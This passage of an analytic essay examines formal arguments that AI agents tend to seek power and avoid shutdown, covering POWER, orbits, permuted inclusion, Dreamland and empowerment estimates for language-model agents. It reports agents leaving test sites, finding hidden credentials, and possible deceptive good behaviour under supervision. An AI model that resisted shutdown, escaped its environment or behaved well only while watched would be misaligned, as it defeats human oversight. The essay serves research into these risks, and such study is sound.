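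Interiority requires the agent's options to expand in every direction. More money, energy or computing power might do this by improving the agent's chances whatever it tries to do. From any lottery in B, the agent could then shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and stay within A. So any agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains by moving from B to A, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to do so. Under inclusion alone, some agents would accept such a risk and others would accept none.

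Neither relation can compare positions that lead to different outcomes. In the rooms example, suppose the outcome is where the agent is after a fixed number of steps. The study leads to the study or the library, and the off state leads only to off, so neither set of outcomes includes the other. If we relabel "off" as "study", the study offers everything the off state does and more. Permuted inclusion allows this relabeling, so it ranks both the study and the kitchen above the off state, but it ties the two rooms, as empowerment does. If the outcome is instead the whole path over two steps, the study ranks above the kitchen because it offers four paths and the kitchen offers three.

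Relabelling makes more comparisons possible but weakens the predictions. Tarsney shows this with an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers strictly more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. With random goals, the two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

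Permuted interiority restores a prediction, but only under a demanding condition. The condition never holds in a fully predictable world, because every position gives the agent at least one certain outcome. Certain outcomes are at the corners of the triangle, and a corner can't be in the interior of any region.

Most pairs of positions remain unranked under all four relations, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose one position lets an agent secure either of two outcomes for certain, but never a third. Another lets it give any one of the three a probability of 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others. Neither set fits inside the other under any relabelling, because only the first offers certainty and only the second gives all three outcomes a chance. Average optimal value does rank them. With independent, uniformly random utilities, the first is worth about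 0.667 and the second 0.675. Other distributions of utilities can reverse that small difference, which is why Tarsney can prove that no complete ranking predicts choices under all of them.

Tarsney expects his relations to be more informative about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position offers nearly every option that any other position does, so trade-offs matter less. He thinks the relations may predict little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off some attractive options.

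### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

All these calculations require a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for an AI agent that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) therefore tried to estimate empowerment from records of what agents did.

Effective empowerment changes the definition of empowerment in two ways. It measures how much an action influences the state at a random later moment, with nearer moments more likely, so a discount rate replaces the fixed horizon that Turner and colleagues criticised. It also uses the agent's own way of choosing actions instead of the best possible one. The score therefore depends on both the agent and its environment, and a clumsy agent scores lower than a skilled one in the same place.

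This is hard to estimate by counting when states are described in text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar lists. It then trains neural networks to distinguish the observation that followed from observations taken from other runs, once using only the present observation and once also using the agent's action. The estimate is higher when the action helps more.

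The researchers tested the method on two games small enough that they could calculate the right answer directly. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it, and in the other, it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The estimates closely followed the calculated values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers removed the prompt's instruction to reason step by step before acting, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents' average reward also fell.

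Song and colleagues mainly hypothesize that effective empowerment tracks how well an agent does on average over many goals, which would make it an easy-to-compute substitute for POWER-like measures of real systems. They cite a theorem by Myers and colleagues showing that higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that the agent's state in the distant future doesn't depend on what it does now. This excludes irreversible choices, such as avoiding a permanent shutdown, which are central to most arguments about power-seeking.

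The evidence from realistic tasks is mixed. In WebArena, agents complete errands on copies of websites. The researchers tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on four kinds of site. On three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment and average reward had rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, though with so few models this is weak evidence. Shopping tasks showed no relation, perhaps because the difficulty was in reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all sixteen model-site pairs, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16.

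In a customer-service test, the researchers compared three sizes of one model. On airline tasks, the larger versions had higher estimates, rising from 0.59 to 0.74. On retail tasks, where all three failed nearly everything, the order reversed. The smaller versions made up many kinds of invalid command and got many kinds of error message in return, so their actions influenced what came next, but only by changing which error appeared.

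Qwen2.5-32B did badly on a copy of Reddit but had a fairly high estimate. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say that this artificially inflated the estimate, which is right if the estimate is meant to predict success at the task. As a measure of power, however, the high estimate seems correct, because an agent that can leave its test environment can affect more things than one that can't.

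The researchers also tested whether the method could detect when an agent gains new access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and hid the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. The method's estimate, averaged by run, was 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames alone.

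This is promising for monitoring, because nobody had specified in advance that logging in was important. But the negative values must come from errors in the approximation, since true mutual information can't be below zero, and those errors aren't small compared with the gap between valid and invalid attempts. The agents also needed to log in to do their assigned tasks, so the test shows that the method can detect a gain in access but provides little evidence about whether it could separate a legitimate gain from an illegitimate one.

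Using the agent's own choices has a more basic limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who pursues a known goal without randomness generates no information of this kind, because nobody learns anything new from seeing the action. An AI agent with one fixed goal and a firm plan could therefore control a great deal and still have an effective empowerment of zero. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents many different goals, so that their actions varied. The estimate also leaves out any ability that an agent never uses while researchers are recording it, so a low score would be little reassurance about a system that might hide what it can do.

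## Which reward functions are averaged

POWER is an average over reward functions, so changing the reward distribution can reverse which of two states has more POWER. For example, the distribution could put all its probability on one reward function, which gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. In the rooms example, the off state would then have a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the study would have a POWER of 0, so switching off would be the agent's most power-seeking action. Turner and colleagues raise this case and ask in what sense the off state has less POWER than a room like the study.

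A much milder change has the same effect. Suppose rewards are still independent and uniformly random, but the designers make shutdown fairly attractive, so the reward for being off falls between 0.6 and 1. The off state now has a POWER of 0.8 and the study still has 2/3, although nothing about the building or the agent's abilities has changed.

### Counting the versions of a goal

Turner and colleagues compare states across a family of reward functions. They build this family, called an orbit, by taking one reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. They then count how many reward functions in the orbit rank one state above another.

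An orbit is easy to work out by hand if the only states are off, the study and the library, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that is off collects the off reward forever. An agent in the study can collect the better of the study and library rewards. With a single reward function there is nothing to average, so the best reward available from each state is its POWER score.

| Reward for off | Reward for study | Reward for library | POWER of off | POWER of study |
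|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The study scores higher than the off state in four versions and lower in two. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit.

Whatever the three rewards are, at least as many versions favour the study as favour the off state. If off scores higher, its reward is larger than the rewards of both rooms, so swapping the rewards of off and the study gives a version in which the study scores higher. Different versions stay different after this swap, so each version that favours off has its own partner that favours the study.

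Distributions over reward functions have orbits too. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reassigning the rewards changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member. The distribution that rewards only shutdown has an orbit of eight, because the rooms example has eight states (the start, off, the hall, the study, the library and three on the left) and each member rewards a different one. Two of the eight favour the study over the off state (those that reward the study or the library), and one favours the off state. The other five are ties, because the agent can't reach the rewarded state from either. In this literature, a claim about "most" reward functions means that in every orbit at least as many members are on one side as on the other, so two of eight is enough here because only one favours the off state.

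### What holds for most reward functions

Turner and colleagues prove that, by this count, states with more options have more POWER. An "option" here is a whole pattern of visits to states, with later visits discounted. A pattern is worth following if it is the single best one for at least one reward function and discount rate. Suppose we can swap the names of states in pairs so that every pattern worth following from state B becomes a pattern available from state A. Then, at any discount rate, the count finds more POWER at A than at B at least as often as the reverse.

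The study and the kitchen meet this condition. If we swap "kitchen" with "study" and "pantry" with "library", the kitchen's two patterns (staying put and alternating) are both available from the study. The study also lets the agent move to the library and stay there. That extra pattern is worth following, so the study ranks strictly above the kitchen in some orbits.

The same result shows that at least as many versions rank the kitchen above the off state as below it. But Turner and colleagues warn against combining the two comparisons. The versions that rank the off state below the kitchen may not be the ones that rank the kitchen below the study, so the comparisons don't prove that most versions rank the study highest, the kitchen second and the off state lowest.

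In a companion result, actions that keep more options open tend to seek more POWER and tend to be optimal. This requires that the agent's options after the more open action include a relabelled copy of its options after the other action. The claim about POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to the point of choice after taking the less open action. The claim about optimality requires that the agent can reach what follows each action only by taking that action immediately.

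Going right rather than left from the start meets all of these conditions. But with an extra corridor between the hall and the two rooms on the right, the agent would reach the study a step later than it would reach the kitchen. Relabelling would then no longer produce an exact match, so the result about actions wouldn't apply. Turner and colleagues describe symmetries of this kind as hard to satisfy.

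Delays don't matter to an agent that is perfectly patient (γ = 1) and cares only about its average reward per step in the long run. For such agents, Turner and colleagues prove a result that needs much less symmetry. If there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, then for any one of them, every orbit has at least as many members that favour ending up elsewhere as members that favour ending up there. If there are at least three such states, some orbits have strictly more members that favour ending up elsewhere.

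The claim that patient agents tend to avoid shutdown is about what most reward functions favour. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so it must avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that runs into a ghost is stuck in a "game over" state, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring system.

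The theorem applies equally to the library, since most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. The difference is that an agent can visit the library and leave. Similarly, a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still cross it many times.

Turner and colleagues have only a partial result for agents that are very patient but not perfectly so. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave proving a similar result about which action is optimal to future work.

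All of these results count every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that this is an assumption, because some versions may be much more likely to arise in practice. In the orbit of six, for example, designers might have a 40% chance of choosing each of the two versions that reward shutdown most, and a 5% chance of choosing each of the other four. The agent would still go to the study under four of the six versions, but the probability that it shuts itself down would be 80%.

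Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but this is a claim about design and training, which counting versions of a reward function doesn't address.

### Why ignorance can't rank every position

Equal counting makes most sense for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. If nothing distinguishes one outcome from another, there is no reason to think one way of assigning the rewards is more likely than another. But this ignorance can't support a complete ranking of positions, which Tarsney proves impossible.

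His proof uses a choice between two positions. With three possible outcomes, they work as follows:

- **Rule one out:** the agent eliminates one outcome, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/2.
- **Boost one:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and each of the other two has a probability of 1/5.

The best result an agent can get depends on the shape of its preferences.

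| The agent's goal | Rule one out | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (utilities 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome can eliminate it and be certain of something good, while an agent that likes only one would rather make that outcome more probable. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent prefers to eliminate an outcome exactly when it values the middle one at more than 1/3.

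We can have no idea which outcome is the odd one out and still expect nearly all agents to have one of these shapes. Tarsney's assumptions permit other shapes but allow them to be very unlikely. So a random agent is almost certain to rule out an outcome under some distributions and to boost one under others. Whichever position a ranking puts higher, it predicts the wrong choice under some distribution. Ranking the two positions equally is also wrong, because it implies that neither choice is more likely.

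Comparing goals within an orbit doesn't settle this either. Reassigning the utilities 0, 1, 1 among the outcomes always gives one bad outcome and two good ones, so goals with one good outcome and two bad ones are in a different orbit. All three goals in the first orbit favour ruling an outcome out, and all three in the second favour boosting one.

Which of the two positions has the higher average optimal value depends on the distribution of utilities. With independent, uniformly random utilities, the average is 0.625 for ruling out one outcome and 0.6 for boosting one. If each utility is instead the fifth power of such a number, which makes most outcomes nearly worthless, the averages are about 0.24 and 0.25, and the ranking reverses. Both distributions treat the three outcomes alike, so a designer who uses POWER has to choose the shape of the utility distribution as well as which states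 goals might favour.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, because an agent with it can always be certain of its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose a third position lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the others. Every agent prefers this to boosting one outcome. An agent prefers ruling one out only if its middle outcome is worth more than about 98% of its best, and even then it gains at most 0.01.

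How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose its only alternative is to rule out one outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome would accept up to a 50% chance of its worst outcome in exchange for a chance at absolute power, but an agent that dislikes only one would accept no risk, because it can already get everything it wants by ruling that outcome out. This fits Tarsney's qualification that absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good, or one that would have to give up a lot to get it.

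### Does ignorance describe real agents?

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and he allows that they may predictably have values that discourage them from seeking power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted online, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow acknowledges that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any other possible desire. He then assumes, only for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are a random sample of all the possible ones, and examines what follows.

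In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds less convergence among rational agents with random desires than Bostrom's list would suggest. In Gallow's analysis, these agents are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires and having more choices later. The last bias is close to Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open, but Tarsney notes that Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the truly convergent goals.

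Gallow explained in an online discussion that by "bias" he means only that a random agent makes the choice more often than it would by choosing blindly. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and its utilities are independent and uniformly random. If it chose blindly, it would pick the toss one time in three, but the toss is its best option with a probability of 7/24, or about 29%. That is a bias against leaving the outcome to chance, but nobody could safely predict a single agent's choice from it.

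A bias towards something also doesn't determine how much the agent would give up to get it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of countries, which seek power without wiping out every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. They regard exactly how strong convergence arguments are as an open question.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about actual agents from permuted goals. He imagines an agent in the rooms example that assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 each to the kitchen and the pantry, 1 each to the study and the library, and 0 to everything else. This agent switches itself off. It would have gone elsewhere under most reassignments of those numbers, but it acts only on the values it has.

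Thorstad uses an example from his own life to answer the objection that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other versions. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. One of the two ways of assigning those values would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder, with their own very low values, 18 of the 24 possible assignments favour a crime. But listing more crimes doesn't raise the chance that he would have grown up to be a criminal from one half to three quarters.

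Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint that he calls designer neutrality. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will actually make, but a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

I think the objection succeeds against using the count as a probability, but the count still measures how much a design process has to get right. Nearly every ten-digit number would fail to reach your dentist, yet you usually get through because you don't dial at random. If your phone garbled a few digits, though, the number of wrong numbers would matter. We need to know how accurately training picks out the intended goal, and whether its errors are scattered or tend in a particular direction.

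### Decision-makers that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to agents that don't choose optimally. They consider any decision rule with adjustable settings, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces an agent. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it picks from the first set, someone could rearrange its settings so that it picks from the second.

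In the orbit of six above, every version that favours off has two such rearrangements. One swaps the reward of off with that of the study, and the other with that of the library. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if there are always n distinct rearrangements of this kind, each orbit has at least n times as many settings that lead to the second set as to the first. Here n is two, which gives the ratio of four to two.

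The theorem can apply even to a simple rule. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A rule that picks death whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explores so poorly that none of the rewards they consider would get it out of the first room. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword further on. Swapping those two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, since developers want methods they can use to teach many different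 tasks.

This removes the assumption of optimal choice, which is an advance, but it doesn't answer Thorstad. If developers can direct a process toward many goals, they can also direct it toward the one they want. Turner and Tadepalli list an agent aligned with human interests among the cases where their results aren't concerning. They also note that the reward used in training may not be the goal the agent ends up with.

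Thorstad's objection does bear on one condition of their theorem, which is that the rearranged settings must belong to the set of settings under consideration. If that set contains only goals that rank helping the old lady above every crime, any rearrangement that favours a crime falls outside it, and the theorem does not apply. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on which goals training leaves in the set.

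### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

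Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume it can't get from there to any state it saw in training. Rewards for the new states never affected its behaviour in training, so we can swap them freely and still have a goal compatible with its training. If the agent is patient enough and could keep returning to any of n new states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

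Some of this result comes from the way shutdown is modeled, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect another state's reward repeatedly. Suppose there are two rooms where the agent could stay forever, and γ is 0.9. Staying in a room is worth ten times that room's reward, so shutting down is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the better room. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1 in 300, far below the theorem's upper bound of 1 in 3.

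Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards were as likely to be negative as positive, both rooms would have negative rewards a quarter of the time, and a very patient agent would then shut down to avoid them.

The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. Under this assumption, training determines the agent's goals in familiar situations but gives us no information about its goals in new ones. CoinRun suggests that this is wrong. The compatible set includes reward functions that assign unrelated random numbers to every place the agent hasn't seen, but the agent didn't behave as if it had one of these. It kept pursuing a simple goal that had worked in training, and anyone who had noticed that the coin was always at the end could have guessed that goal.

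Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they hope later work will relax. Their paper still shows that good behaviour in training can leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined. How bad that is depends on how goals carry over to new situations.

### What would suit systems trained in 2026?

Developers usually train large language models first to predict text written by people, and then on feedback about their answers and on tasks, such as coding, where a computer can check the result. This is unlike drawing a reward for each state at random, because the text describes what people want and why, and the feedback favours some goals over others. A system trained this way is also likely to treat similar situations similarly. A realistic distribution of reward functions would therefore be far from symmetric, but researchers disagree about which goals it would favour.

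Thorstad expects the distribution of goals to lean towards acceptable ones. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. Thorstad argues that systems trained on a wide range of human knowledge are much less likely to misread a goal than the simple game-playing agents in the usual examples.

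*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite. On its account, a system with misaligned goals that reach far beyond its immediate task would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, so training would reinforce its misaligned goals. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, counting reward functions equally could understate the danger, because training would favour goals that motivate power-seeking.

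Both views predict GPT-4o's answer, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A system with decent values would refuse to give people tumours, and so would a system that had learned which answers its supervisors reward. The argument for deceptive good behaviour is also incomplete, because it assumes a system that already has far-reaching misaligned goals without giving a reason to expect them. To distinguish the two views, we would need evidence of what systems do when they have something to gain and don't believe that anyone is checking.

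A simple mixture shows what such evidence would need to measure. Suppose that with probability w, training gives a system a goal under which it accepts shutdown in new situations, and that otherwise its goal is drawn at random in the way Krakovna and Kramar describe. Suppose also that their lower bound is exact.

| Chance that training succeeds (w) | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 9 other states | Chance of avoiding shutdown, 99 other states |
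|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.99% |

Making training more reliable changes the result far more than adding ninety states to the environment, which barely affects it. The theorems are about the number of states and give no information about w. To estimate w, developers would have to train many systems with different data, rewards and random starting points, then record what each one does in situations that training didn't cover.

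A designer who wants to measure an agent's position rather than predict its behaviour has more freedom in choosing the distribution of reward functions. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods, even though no household buys exactly that basket. Similarly, a designer can choose a fixed set of goals and use POWER to compare how well different positions would serve them. The designer should still publish that choice and report how far the distribution can change before the ranking of positions changes. In the rooms example, with every other reward uniformly random, the study has more POWER than the off state until the average reward for being off passes 2/3.

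## How the description of states changes the score

When every state gets its own independent reward, a state's POWER depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. In the rooms example, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the study has 2/3. Suppose the machine has a status light that keeps working after shutdown, and a standby program lets the agent set it to any of nine colours. If the model counts each colour as a separate state, there are nine off states. From any of them, the agent can stay or move to any other in one step, so it can always get the highest of nine random rewards. That maximum averages 9/10, so each off state has a POWER of 9/10.

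Switching off therefore seeks more POWER than walking into the hall, where POWER is only 2/3. Only the model has changed, since the light was always there and nobody in the building need care what colour it is.

How much the score changes depends on what the agent controls as well as on the number of states. The last column below gives the chance that a very patient agent with independent, uniformly random rewards does best by switching off at the start.

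| Description of shutdown | POWER once off | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 1/2 | 24% |
| Nine colours, agent can change the colour at any time | 9/10 | 74% |
| Nine colours, agent picks one for good as it switches off | 1/2 | 74% |
| Nine colours, chance picks one for good | 1/2 | 11% |

If the agent picks a colour permanently, it has no choices left afterwards, so its POWER is 1/2 again. But switching off is still usually the best plan, because one of the nine colours probably has the highest reward. If the colour is random, the extra states make switching off less likely to be the best plan, since an average of nine random rewards is rarely very high.

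Merging states can remove a difference just as easily. One participant in an online discussion of Turner's work proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Death and survival are then one final state each, so avoiding the ghost no longer seeks more POWER than running into it.

Counting states can still detect a real advantage. Another participant described an experiment with chess programs that gave every position an arbitrary value. Programs that searched further ahead consistently beat those that searched less far. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme value, so the programs that searched further tended to choose moves that kept their pieces mobile, which is useful in real chess. But the rules of chess determine which positions count as different, and there are no such rules for a model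 of a building.

### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this into an objection to the theorems about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open applies to it. Entering Dreamland is then optimal for at least as many versions of any reward function as going left, and for at least as many as going right.

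Three dream states are enough for this, because they can stand in for the hall, the study and the library and copy every route through them. As before, though, winning each comparison separately doesn't mean winning overall. With uniformly random rewards, a very patient agent has about a 49% chance of entering Dreamland if there are three dream states, and about a 97% chance if there are a hundred.

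Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, since developers could build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If a huge network is worth little more to an agent than a single shutdown state, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from its being a single state. Thorstad added in his earlier paper that we would then have to discuss how agents evaluate states, and that most of Turner and colleagues' results wouldn't help with that.

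The first reply offers developers less than he suggests. In the model, nobody can interrupt Dreamland, but a real machine needs electricity, and someone could unplug it. If we add "unplugged" as a final state, most reward functions favour dreaming over being unplugged. An agent that valued one of its dreams highly would have a reason to secure its power supply before it started dreaming, so Dreamland would recreate the problem it was meant to solve.

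The second reply also damages the defenders' case less than Thorstad suggests. Valuing similar states alike might reduce all the sheep-counting to one outcome, while curing a disease, building a bridge and writing an opera would remain three. A defender could then count only outcomes that goals are likely to distinguish, and shutdown might still offer fewer of them. But someone has to decide which outcomes those are, because the theorem doesn't specify them. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against counting raw states, but leaves open whether a better count would give a similar answer.

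### Who decides what the states are?

A similar dispute arose online years before Dreamland. A critic suggested that one state in one of Turner's diagrams might really be a million states that look alike to us. If so, most reward functions would favour going there, and the theorems would depend on how someone chose to draw the diagram.

Turner said he used to believe this but had concluded that it was wrong. Using Pac-Man as an example, he asked why we couldn't say that the "game over" state after the red ghost catches the player is secretly five googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). He answered that the agent's design determines what the states are. An agent that plays Pac-Man receives some input, such as an image of the screen, and produces some output, such as a direction to move. If the next screen depends only on the present screen and the move, then these input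 and output encodings fix the states and transitions. Claiming that there are five googolplex versions of "game over" means claiming that the agent's reward function could tell them all apart. That is false, and we can check it without running the agent. Turner accepted that if the claim were true, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

An agent can't pursue a difference it can't represent. For example, a diner who can't tell two wines apart gains nothing from a choice between them.

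But small design decisions still affect the count. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so dying in different corners leads to different terminal states. Some of the outcomes a surviving player keeps open are therefore just later deaths with a different final screen. If the screen went black at every death, those outcomes would merge into one, even though the game would play the same.

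Another participant objected that someone still has to choose the interface between the agent and the world. Turner agreed that no single architecture is correct. He said a forecaster should combine the facts about the environment with her beliefs about how developers will build the agent and what reward function it will have given that design. He argued that the prediction then leaves no room for subjective choice.

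This works well for a simple game-playing program but helps much less in evaluating a trained neural network. A chatbot's input is the text so far, which is easy to inspect, but the distinctions it makes when pursuing a goal are harder to inspect. Krakovna and Kramar describe a trained agent's goal as a set of internal representations of features that it favours or disfavours, and for simplicity they treat this as a reward function. Turner later said that his theorems are informative about goals inside an agent, expressed in the terms it uses to plan, and not about the best policies for a training reward. For such goals, the relevant encoding is inside the network, and knowing the input format doesn't reveal it.

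Suppose an evaluator gives probability q to the network distinguishing the nine colours of the status light, and otherwise assumes that it treats them as one. Her estimate of the POWER of being off is

1/2 + 0.4q

This exceeds the study's 2/3 when q is above 5/12, or about 42%, so which position she calls more powerful depends on a guess about the inside of the network. Turner's reply shows that the guess has a right answer, but it doesn't give her a way to find it. The reply also weakens one of the main attractions of an outcome definition, which was that a designer could apply it without looking inside the agent. She still has to know what the agent can tell apart, though perhaps not what it wants.

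### Goals about histories and actions

Every goal so far has assigned rewards to single states. Goals can also depend on a whole sequence of events or on the agent's own conduct, and such goals give very different results.

In this example, an agent has a red button, a green button and a lamp. It first decides whether to let its operators disconnect the lamp, then presses one button at each of ten steps. The lamp shows the colour of the last button pressed if it is connected and stays dark otherwise. The table assumes that each outcome has an independent random value.

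| What the goal is about | Outcomes if connected | Outcomes if disconnected | Chance that disconnection is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the lamp | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Everything the lamp shows | 1,024 | 1 | 1/1,025 |
| Everything the lamp shows and every button pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same pattern in a similar example, in which an agent flips the pixels of an image. Random goals about everything the agent observes give it a much stronger reason to stay in control than random goals about final states do. If goals can also depend on the agent's own actions, the reason disappears, because such goals can favour any behaviour. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, gives the example of a robot whose constant twitching is optimal if its goal rewards exactly those twitches.

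The critic used this to argue that POWER is fragile. We can add a log of the agent's actions to any environment. Every sequence of actions then leads to its own state, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. If the same number of actions is available everywhere, the map becomes a tree that branches in the same way at every point. With independent rewards, every state in that tree has the same POWER, but adding a log surely doesn't make money or survival useless.

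Turner replied that adding the log changes the goals as well as the states. In the original environment, no reward function depended on the log. If we use the same reward functions in the larger environment, so that rewards still don't depend on the log, every POWER score and every best action stays the same. The differences between scores vanish only if we draw a new independent reward for each combination of world and log.

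He also objected that this log would have to be supernatural, because it would keep recording the agent's choices after an explosion had destroyed the agent, which a security camera in the room couldn't do. The critic answered that the agent needn't be destroyed. Someone could lock it in a box, where it could still act without affecting anything outside.

The critic seems to be right about the box. A robot that can wave its arms in 1,024 ways inside a small box has as many possible histories as one that runs a company and has 1,024 possible plans. If each history had an independent reward, the two positions would score equally, even though locking someone up is among the clearest ways to take away their power. Turner's reply about goals still better explains what went wrong, because nearly all of those rewards would be for patterns of arm-waving that nobody would train a robot to care about.

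Some real goals concern actions, such as when developers train chatbots not to lie, whatever lying might achieve. The table gives little information about such systems, because a rule against lying is nothing like a random preference among sequences of button presses. But it suggests that the usual incentive to gain power comes from caring about what happens in the world, and that goals about an agent's own conduct need not produce it.

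### Giving similar states similar rewards

One way to handle the status light is to make the rewards of the nine off states depend mostly on something they share. Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER already permits this, since it allows rewards to be correlated in any way. Let the reward for being off with colour i be

(1 − w) × U + w × Vᵢ

U is a random number shared by all nine colours, and Vᵢ is a separate random number for each one, all uniform between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how much the colour matters. The agent can pick the best colour but can't change U, so its POWER when off is

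(1 − w) × 1/2 + w × 9/10 = 1/2 + 0.4w

At w = 0.1 this is 0.54, below the study's 2/3. If w is less than 1/3, being off scores below the study however many colours there are. The same repair would work for Dreamland.

The formula is the same as the evaluator's estimate, with w in place of q. Not knowing whether a network can distinguish the colours affects the average in the same way as knowing that it can but expecting the difference to matter to it only a little.

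The repair relies on treating the rooms differently from the colours. If the study and the library also share most of their reward, with the same weight w, the study's POWER falls to 1/2 + w/6, and the off states score higher again for every w above zero. To get the sensible answer, the designer has to judge that two colours of a light are more alike than two rooms, which is easy here but harder elsewhere. For example, two passwords that differ by one character look almost identical, but only one opens the account. Song and colleagues' method for language-model agents faces the same problem, because it uses another model to determine which descriptions are alike.

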